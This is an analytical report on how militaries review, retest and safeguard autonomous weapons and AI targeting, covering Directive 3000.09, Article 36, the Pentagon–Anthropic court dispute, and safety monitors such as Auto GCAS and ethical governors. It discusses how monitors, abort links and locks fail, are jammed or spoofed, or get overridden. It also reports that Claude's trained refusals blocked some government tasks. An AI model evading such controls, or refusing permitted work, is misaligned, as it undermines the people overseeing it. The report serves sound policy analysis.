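The drone unit's aircraft hunt for vehicles, so the exemption for defence does not apply to them. They need no senior review if they can work only by consent. Adding a veto mode makes the review necessary, even if the unit rarely uses that mode. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in this way without approval. But if officials approved both modes at the start, the directive does not require another senior review each time the unit's commander switches between them.

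The directive requires a new review of a modified version of an approved weapon if it differs "substantially" from the original and so falls outside the earlier approval. The difference can be in the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so whether a change needs a new review depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first approval.

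This list does not mention the number of aircraft per operator, the layout of the screen or the crew's training. In the earlier example, wrong strikes under veto nearly tripled when the operator received twice as many proposals. A unit could cause the same increase by giving each operator twice as many aircraft, and this probably would not count as modifying the weapon.

Under the directive, the department's acquisition rules must require someone to document why a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the responsible service or agency asks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver of the senior review.

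### How testers check a change

Any change after the first operational test must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not made critical safety features worse. This is a regression test, although the 2023 text does not use the term. Testers must also identify any new operating states (conditions the system can be in). If a change alters the state transition matrix (the rules for which states can follow which), the whole system may need another operational test.

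For the drone unit, part of the matrix would look like this:

| Situation | Next state under consent | Next state under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed, operator says yes | Attack | Attack |
| Target proposed, operator says no | Patrol | Patrol |
| Target proposed, operator does not answer in time | Patrol | Attack |
| Attack under way, link lost | Return home | Return home |

The switch from consent to veto changes one entry in the third row, and a tester comparing the two versions would see it immediately. The loss-of-link setting the commander introduced to counter jamming would change the last row from "return home" to "continue the attack".

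New recognition software changes which targets the aircraft proposes, but the aircraft still proposes a target and waits for an answer, so nothing in this table changes. The update still needs testing because the rule covers any change. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, largely determines how much testing is appropriate, since the Director sets the standards for testing changes and directs the work.

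The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a system's operating state and so require new tests, though the directive's rules on retesting do not mention it by name. Retraining a model and delivering a new version is plainly a change. A model that keeps learning during missions is harder to deal with, because nobody delivers a new version for testers to examine.

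The directive partly covers this case by requiring monitoring. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the data the system receives and in how people use it. Good monitoring could detect drift in the software's performance, as well as operators who have begun to approve everything.

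Testers must also confirm that developers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour, which is useful when a fault appears in combat. But each correction also alters the system, so a force that reprograms its drones every week needs testers who can check the changes that often.

AI now writes some of the corrections. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams to record which models and significant datasets they used. Those records would help investigators trace a fault. But the reviewer, like an operator who approves targets, may check less carefully after a long run of correct proposals.

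### When an update makes a weapon new

Lawyers must decide whether a force may lawfully use the changed weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

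Article 36 does not define "new". On a narrow reading, a software update is maintenance unless it gives the weapon a new function. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view in its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, and includes later modifications to weapons that have already passed. The disagreement is over whether lawyers approve a piece of equipment or a tested level of performance.

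The broad reading suits machine learning better. A lawyer who approved the drone unit's aircraft presumably relied on tests of how often the aircraft confuse buses with armoured vehicles. Once developers retrain the software, those results describe a version no longer in use. But with an update every two weeks, the broad reading could require 26 legal reviews a year, and lawyers might start to approve updates routinely, as a tired operator does with targets.

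As a compromise, the first review could set limits, such as a maximum error rate for buses and a list of permitted terrains. Lawyers would reopen the case only if tests showed that an update fell outside these limits, so the legal review would be only as reliable as the tests.

Britain is a party to the protocol and has separate rules for military AI, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, and the level of approval it requires depends on the assessed risk, with ministers deciding the most serious cases. In the United States, whether a system needs senior review depends on the category of weapon.

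This difference matters most for software that proposes targets but does not fire weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not seem to cover a decision-support tool like Maven unless the tool is part of a weapon. JSP 936 would cover a British equivalent. A risk-based trigger depends on someone recognising the risk first, so a team that considers an update minor may not refer it to anyone more senior.

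### Two updates to the drone unit

Suppose the drone unit receives an update that alters only target recognition. Developers run the old and new versions on 1,000 stored pictures, and errors fall from 100 to 50. When they compare the results picture by picture, they find that 30 of the new version's 50 errors are on pictures the old version got right. In a regression test, developers should examine those 30 closely. If all of them are wrecks that the software now mistakes for working tanks, the unit will waste munitions. If the software mistakes some buses for tanks, the update may be unacceptable even though it makes fewer errors overall.

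The test collection may also be far too small to measure the errors that matter most, even if it is large enough to measure average accuracy. If the new software mistakes one bus in ten for a target and the collection has 20 pictures of buses, there is a 12% chance that it gets all 20 right. To be 95% confident that the error rate for buses is below 1%, testers would need the software to classify about 300 pictures of buses without a mistake.

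The operators need testing as well, because they are still used to the old software. The directive requires testers to protect "critical safety features" but does not define the term. If testers apply it only to software and hardware, they could approve the update without checking whether operators still catch the new software's mistakes.

A second update changes only the abort display. The old screen had one abort button for each aircraft. The new one has a single button that applies to the highlighted aircraft, which leaves more room for the video. In a software test, the aircraft turns away when the tester highlights it and presses the button. But in use, an operator may highlight the wrong aircraft or take longer to find the right one.

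Suppose an abort used to take two seconds and now takes five. If the aircraft takes 90 seconds to reach its target after approval, and a bus is equally likely to appear at any moment in that time, the three extra seconds mean that about one more bus in 30 appears too late for the operator to stop the strike. Only a trial with operators under realistic pressure would show this.

| | New recognition software | New abort display |
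|---|---|---|
| New senior review | If the algorithms, targets or setting differ enough from those approved | Probably not |
| Retesting under the directive | Yes, to an "appropriate" extent | Yes, to an "appropriate" extent |
| New weapon under Article 36 | Disputed | Unlikely on a narrow reading |
| What a software test would show | Fewer errors overall | The abort command works |
| What that test could miss | New errors on rare objects, and operators' outdated habits | Slower aborts, and aborts sent to the wrong aircraft |

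Before the weapon first enters service, the senior officials must verify that its display is easy to understand and provides clear procedures for deactivating functions. It is unclear whether they must review the display again if it is later redesigned. Yet the law of war requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and this unit's operators would use the abort display to do so.

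### Fewer testers and faster approvals

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which directs these tests, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and stop using contractors. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services carry out most tests themselves and still have a duty to retest, but the cut left fewer independent people to question whether a service had tested enough.

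A second change is a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of defences against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must use tests and approvals from other parts of the government to make comparable decisions faster, and an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation.

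The memo also limits repeat safety reviews. The department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says a service will not review the same system, configuration and use again "unless a material change creates a new risk". (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) This saves work when two bases buy identical equipment. But a large part of a safety review's purpose is to find out whether a change creates a new risk. An official who has to decide this before any review may dismiss a change whose effects are hard to foresee, such as the new abort display.

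Two deployments could also count as the "same use" despite important differences. A jammer that one service tested at a desert base may interfere with airliners when another service installs it near an airport. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, so a careful official could treat the new location as a different use.

A joint task force will coordinate these safety reviews with a new manager for unmanned systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had ordered the military to create that post, which covers offensive and defensive systems and answers directly to senior leadership. A single coordinator could notice that two services have found the same fault, but the person responsible for delivering systems quickly would also help decide how much checking they need.

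The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would concentrate authority further. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it should start work by October 2027. The planners were to discuss "acquisition and service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not legislate.

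The milestones Vincent reported do not give the new command its own test authority, but "service-like" powers could include one. Directive 3000.09 already gives US Special Operations Command the same duties as the services to test its weapons and monitor later changes. If the new command received similar duties, the people testing a changed drone would work for the commander who wanted it in the field. The test office, which has about half its former staff, could still check their work.

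### The case for speed and the case against

The argument for speed is that delay can also be dangerous. Enemies change their jammers and tactics, and a drone with fully tested but outdated software may miss its target or fail to protect a base. If developers update the software every two weeks and a full test takes three months, they will have produced about six newer versions by the time one passes. The counter-drone memo therefore tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

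Directive 3000.09 similarly defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It notes that a force could reach the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

The argument against is that the harm from delay is easier to see than a fault that goes unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a system that the Army had trusted after the previous war. Officials said that an order for a massive first assault had shortened the checks on targets at Minab. A rule that requires written reasons for a refusal also gives busy officials an incentive to approve.

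How long a test takes matters more than either side's general principle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in 50 to a base's air defences contains a fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with 10 people aboard, and that testing catches 80% of such faults. Testing then saves an average of 0.16 lives per update. If enemy drones kill one person a month until the update is installed, about 0.07 people die on average during a two-day test and one during a 30-day test, so only the shorter test saves more lives than are lost waiting for it. The example suggests that a force in a hurry should make its tests faster, and that cutting the number of testers to save time is hard to justify.

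### The order for a new directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, directed the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. No new version had become public by early December. US law requires the defense secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the committees may learn of a new version before the public does.

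The memo describes the update only in general terms. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not repeat the current directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. These requirements differ, because a fully autonomous drone could respect the chain of command if the right officer switched it on, even if nobody could judge the individual strikes. The memo also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The new directive could build a strong standard on that definition.

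EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, said the memo paid only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the memo acknowledged the need for oversight of autonomous weapons, and quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that troops must be very careful about how they use AI in lethal operations. Human Rights Watch had called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, so keeping that directive would not satisfy everyone who opposes a faster process.

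### Plans to let AI start the action

Another Pentagon document describes a larger change of default. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the military had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting, which envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

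The revised doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's quotations. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the revision includes a new chapter on AI, but did not confirm the wording of the passages NDTV carried.

"Human monitoring" could mean that the person watching can stop an attack, which is control by veto, or that the person can only watch, which leaves the system fully autonomous. According to the report, the chapter says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

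The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes future practice. A chapter about the future does not change any weapon's settings, and an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions would still need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. But doctrine does shape what forces train for and what they ask suppliers to build.

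Britain is also debating whether a person must choose each target. Since 2022, its policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to build human control into every stage of such a weapon's life. The Financial Times has since reported that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, according to one line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item about the American doctrine. That second-hand line is not enough to establish what ministers were considering.

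The government might not need to rewrite its policy to let a drone pick its own targets, because "involvement" could mean choosing each target or setting an area and a type of target in advance. Supporters can argue that a jammed drone has no operator to ask. Opponents can reply that a person who sets limits in advance cannot know what will be inside them hours later. If Britain did make the change, JSP 936 would treat it as a question of risk, and lawyers would have to decide whether an existing drone that now picks its own targets is a new weapon or a new method of warfare.

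### Who may restrict a supplier's model

The owner of a weapon usually decides when to change it. The supplier of a commercial AI model may also have a say, and this is the main military question in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

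On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts.

The government's argument is about reliability in wartime, when a commander who plans around a function needs to know that it will work. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

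Anthropic's argument is also about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. He said the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) addressed whether Anthropic could change Claude during an operation. The court found it undisputed that the company has no access to its technology once the military has deployed it in a national security system. The usage limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The government's original risk assessment had relied on the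 claim that Anthropic had such access, but the court wrote that the government had since backed away from that claim.

A supplier can also restrict a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit gave this more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The California court said that one of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the general commercial version of Claude, not the version made for national security work.

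| How a supplier can restrict a model | What it does | What the courts wrote about Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | The terms barred two uses, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically on the deployed model |
| Training | The model refuses certain tasks | Anthropic does this, and refusals had affected government users |
| Changes after deployment | The supplier alters or disables a model already in use | Anthropic undisputedly lacked the access to do this |

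These findings are compatible because a company with no access to the current model could still train a restriction into the next version, which the military would install itself. Testing before installation would help, but a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances is as hard to find as the recognition software's mistakes about buses.

The courts also disagreed about how far this danger justified the government's actions. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority, which thought it reasonable to fear that a "critical defense system" could "fail to engage" if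 it relied on Claude.

The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulation even without bad intent. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

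The courts also heard conflicting accounts of an overseas operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that, according to the D.C. ruling, an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's use in a military mission, leading the department to doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular military operations.

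Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The California injunction against the government's wider measures was still in force after the D.C. ruling.

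Each side has identified a real danger. A restriction that operators do not know about can stop a system when they depend on it. Removing a restriction does not make the model more reliable at the task it is now allowed to perform. The White House memo addresses the first danger by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires rigorous testing, but does not specify which of the government's own changes should require new tests.

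Replacing a supplier is also an alteration. Another company's model will make different mistakes, so staff who had learned Claude's weaknesses will have to learn the new model's. The department would face the same problem if it modified a model itself, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department must be able to do so.

### What the Geneva talks leave to each state

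A treaty could give states a common rule on retesting, but the experts' text from Geneva is not yet a treaty, and states have given themselves two more years to work on it.

A duty to test a weapon before its first use would cover few of the alterations described here, since most of them happen later. To cover them, negotiators would have to agree on which changes require a new assessment, and whether these include changes to displays, staffing and default settings as well as to the weapon itself. They would also have to decide who checks, because inspectors cannot see a software update from outside. In the meantime, parties to Additional Protocol I remain bound by Article 36, and each decides for itself when an update has made a weapon new.

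## Design safeguards and the failures they can cause

Testing and review can catch a bad alteration only if someone recognises that the change matters. Engineers and commanders therefore build in safeguards to limit the harm from a wrong command or a faulty update. But adding a safeguard is also an alteration, and it can create a new way for the system to fail. Nuclear planners have dealt with this problem for decades.

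### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear-armed state wants its weapons always to launch on a legitimate order and never to launch without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one demand tend to work against the other. According to an article in War on the Rocks, states can't simply put "never" first, since deterrence is usually thought to require that retaliation be certain, even after a surprise attack. Narang (2020) adds that some states cannot risk having a force that would "fail impotent" in the worst case. Such states may change their command arrangements during a crisis, which affects the risk of accidental and unauthorised use.

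A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists those it is supposed to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Allies were the original reason for the lock, since the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe.

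The lock helps meet the "never" demand, but a crew with a valid order and no code cannot use its weapon. An attack that destroys a headquarters or cuts communications could leave many crews in that position. Before the locks were introduced, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

A government can reduce this danger by releasing the codes early in a crisis, but then the lock no longer restrains a crew that has them, just when a false alarm or a frightened officer is most dangerous. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

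A force can also keep a lock but make it useless. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the combination for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Both statements could be true, because no one has ever launched a Minuteman in war. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused permissive action links with other systems that control use. If Blair was right about the zeroes, it is still an example of a force putting readiness first without removing any hardware.

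The United States has used permissive action links since the 1960s, though some of its tactical weapons still lacked them in 1974. Their long use shows that the locks are practical, but it can't show how many unauthorised explosions they prevented, because guards, procedures and crew discipline also helped to prevent them.

The drone unit could adopt a similar lock by requiring a code from headquarters for each strike. That would stop a rogue operator, but it would also let anyone who could jam the codes stop the whole unit from striking.

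### A monitor that takes over from the pilot

Run-time assurance uses a simple, separately checked monitor that takes over when a complex controller, either a computer or a person, is about to break a safety limit. The best-documented military example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the system to explain the general method:

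1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
3. If the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft will clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The hardest design decision was when the system should take over. The Auto GCAS team defined an unnecessary activation by time, measured from the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier designers had tried to use height, but height alone doesn't show how soon an aircraft will hit the ground. An aircraft 1,000 metres above flat ground hits it in 5 seconds if it descends at 200 metres per second, and in 50 seconds if it descends at 20.

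In a 1995 study to find an acceptable threshold, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated their timing and anxiety. The team used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. The team counts an activation as justified if the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

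The collision avoidance system waits so long because its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. They chose this order because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

Suppose a version of the automatic recovery system that acts early would prevent every crash when switched on, but its false alarms led one pilot in ten to turn it off. If all pilots faced the same risk, it would prevent 90% of crashes. A version that acts later, prevents 98% of crashes and stays on in every aircraft would save more lives. Flight tests also helped to reduce false alarms. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, after which engineers adjusted the path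 predictions, altitude margins and cockpit interface.

At first, pilots in an early test programme could override any part of a recovery. The testers found that pushing the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so they blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. Removing this partial control made the system safer, and the pilot could still pull up harder or cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick. In the version that entered service, the pilot can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

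Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust. The sample was small and specialised, and some co-authors came from the test programme. Ordinary pilots also resisted the system at first, but Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, said their opinion reversed within weeks of its arrival in the fleet (AOPA, *Automation saves another pilot*).

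Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the manufacturer's higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The laboratory and the manufacturer both helped to develop the system and have an interest in its success, but in a recovery like the one in Arizona, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The counts do not include unnecessary activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The often-quoted figure of 98% is a design estimate based on past accidents, not a success rate in service.

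The system also creates new risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a recovery approaches. They help the pilot anticipate the recovery, but could also help a reckless pilot fly closer to the limit. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance introduces more parts that can fail and more points open to cyberattack. To avoid causing harm itself, Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a supporting sensor fails. The pilot is then without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would be enough.

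### Why altitude is easier to check than lawfulness

Hobbs and colleagues write safety limits as inequalities that must always hold. For Auto GCAS, a simplified version is:

Height of the aircraft − height of the terrain − safety margin ≥ 0

The aircraft can measure or look up every term. The monitor has to act while a safe recovery is still possible, because an aircraft that is above the ground, and so within the limit, may already be diving too fast to recover.

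The same reasoning applies to a boundary around the drone unit's patrol area. A quadcopter flying at 30 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at least 90 metres before the boundary. If new motors raise the speed to 40 metres per second, the stopping distance becomes 160 metres, and a monitor that still uses the 90-metre figure lets the aircraft overshoot the boundary by 70 metres.

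This kind of monitor is especially useful for systems that change often because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not verify it again when they change the main controller. The drone unit could install new recognition software every week, and the same monitor would keep the aircraft inside the boundary. However, the guarantee covers only that limit, and it fails if a change affects the speed, braking or sensors on which the monitor depends. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on safety filters for an experimental F-16, notes that run-time assurance can supervise flight controllers too complex to verify directly. The supervision it describes does not cover targeting.

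No instrument measures whether an attack is lawful. That can depend on who is using a vehicle and for what, whether the people in it are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A second recognition program used as a monitor might repeat the first program's mistake, because its output would be another estimate from the same picture.

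The safe response is also less obvious for an armed drone, because holding fire may leave troops undefended, whereas a fighter about to hit a mountain should almost always pull up.

Designers can have a system monitor measurable substitutes for lawfulness, such as the distance to the nearest school on a map. This would prevent some unlawful strikes if the map is right, but a map can soon be out of date because people can turn a barracks into a school within months. A monitor that used the military database still listing the site in Minab as a target would also have been wrong.

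### A separate way to abort

If the same program selects targets and carries out abort commands, one fault can disable both. Engineers can give the abort command its own receiver, power supply and simple circuit. Rocket test ranges use this principle in flight termination systems, which can destroy a rocket even if its guidance computer has failed. There is much less public evidence on such separate channels for combat drones.

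Suppose the drone unit's mission software fails to carry out one abort in 100. Adding a separate receiver with the same failure rate would cut failures to one in 10,000, if the two faults are independent. But if jamming blocks both radios in 20% of attacks, the overall failure rate only falls from 20.8% to 20.0%, because the second receiver does almost nothing against jamming. Using a different frequency or a satellite link might help more, but would require more equipment.

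An enemy who can send valid abort commands could stop all of a force's aircraft at once. Encryption makes this harder, but an aircraft that has missed the latest change of codes may then ignore a genuine abort command. The always/never dilemma applies to abort commands too, since they should always work for the operator and never for anyone else.

### Limits of time and area

Limits on time and area do not need a working communications link at the moment of attack. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish, recommends setting controls in advance where live supervision is impossible, for example because of jamming, speed or the number of systems. These controls include limits on when and where a system may operate, preset responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting or disabling it.

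Forces have long used such limits, and software can enforce them reliably, but the limits themselves may be wrong. If friendly troops are 2 kilometres from the edge of the patrol area and advance at 4 kilometres an hour, they reach it in 30 minutes. A one-hour time limit would leave the aircraft free to attack among them for the second half-hour. One wrong digit in a coordinate could move the whole area to a village. An enemy could cause a similar error by sending false satellite navigation signals, so that the aircraft calculated it was still inside the boundary when it was outside.

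Smaller areas and shorter times reduce the harm from these mistakes. They also require more planning and more frequent renewals, and they let more targets escape just outside the boundary. A unit that finds renewals tiresome may start asking for areas far larger than it needs.

### What to do when the link fails

Every uncrewed system needs some loss-of-link behaviour, and none is safe in all circumstances.

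| Behaviour after the link fails | Failure it helps prevent | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | An attack that nobody can abort | Jamming sends every aircraft back, and the enemy follows one to its operators |
| Circle and wait | A mission lost to a brief interruption | The battery runs out over enemy territory |
| Land or stop | A vehicle moving without supervision | The enemy captures it, or it blocks someone's way |
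| Destroy itself | Capture of the aircraft and its software | Debris injures people below, or a minor radio fault costs an aircraft |
| Continue an approved attack | Jamming that protects a valid target | The aircraft strikes although the scene has changed |

The US Navy's drone boats that idled in the water after they stopped accepting commands followed the "stop" approach.

The drone unit could vary how an aircraft responds to a lost link according to the stage of its mission. An aircraft on patrol could circle for a minute and then return home, while one with an approved target could break off unless it was within a few seconds of impact. This would reduce missed attacks and the time without supervision. It would also give operators several rules to remember, so the screen would have to show which one applied to each aircraft. If the enemy learned the rule, it could place its jammers to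 cut the link just before those last few seconds.

### Approval by two people

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons prevents anyone from having access to a weapon alone. It works well against a rogue individual because a saboteur needs an accomplice. But the drone unit's problem is usually an honest mistake about a picture, and two people can make the same mistake.

If one operator catches 80% of the wrong targets and a second independently catches 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. If both look at the same poor image, the second might catch only a quarter of what the first missed, and 15% get through. If the first operator also relaxes because a colleague will check, and catches only 60%, then 30% get through, which is worse than one careful operator working alone. These figures are invented, but they show why a force should not simply multiply the operators' error rates.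 It could make the second check more independent by giving the second operator different information and hiding the first operator's answer.

A second approval also uses up reviews. In the earlier example, the software proposed 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and one operator had time for 60. Two operators working separately could review all 100. Together they could review only 60, because each proposal would need both of them. Assume that each catches 80% independently:

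| How two operators work | Right strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, all 100 reviewed | 90 | 2 |
| Together, under consent | 54 | 0.24 |
| Together, under veto | 90 | 4.24 |

When strikes require consent, pairing the operators nearly eliminates wrong strikes but also prevents 36 right ones. When strikes go ahead unless vetoed, pairing more than doubles the wrong strikes, because 40 proposals go ahead without review. A commander who adds a second reviewer but keeps the veto may therefore make the unit more dangerous.

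Stopping an attack should usually take only one person, because requiring two to agree would use up the few seconds in which an abort could work. The disadvantage is that one mistaken or disloyal operator could halt every attack.

Militaries have long used two-person control to guard against unauthorised nuclear use. Its value for catching targeting errors is still an assumption, but forces could test it with the same simulators they use for single operators.

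### Making the judgement in advance

Several proposals accept that people will be too slow or out of contact at the moment of attack, and have them make their judgements earlier. In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a layer of software between the part of a weapon that suggests an attack and the part that carries it out. It blocks every attack by default, and allows one only if the mission's orders require it and no rule drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement forbids it. The governor then looks for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still excessive.

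Under Arkin's rules, an operator can immediately call off an attack that the governor has permitted. To release an attack that the governor has blocked, the operator must take explicit responsibility, and the system keeps a record for later review. This makes the more dangerous override harder. But if the governor often blocks valid attacks, operators may come to treat these blocks as a formality. Forbidding operators to release blocked attacks would prevent that, but could leave troops without help when the software blocks an attack by mistake.

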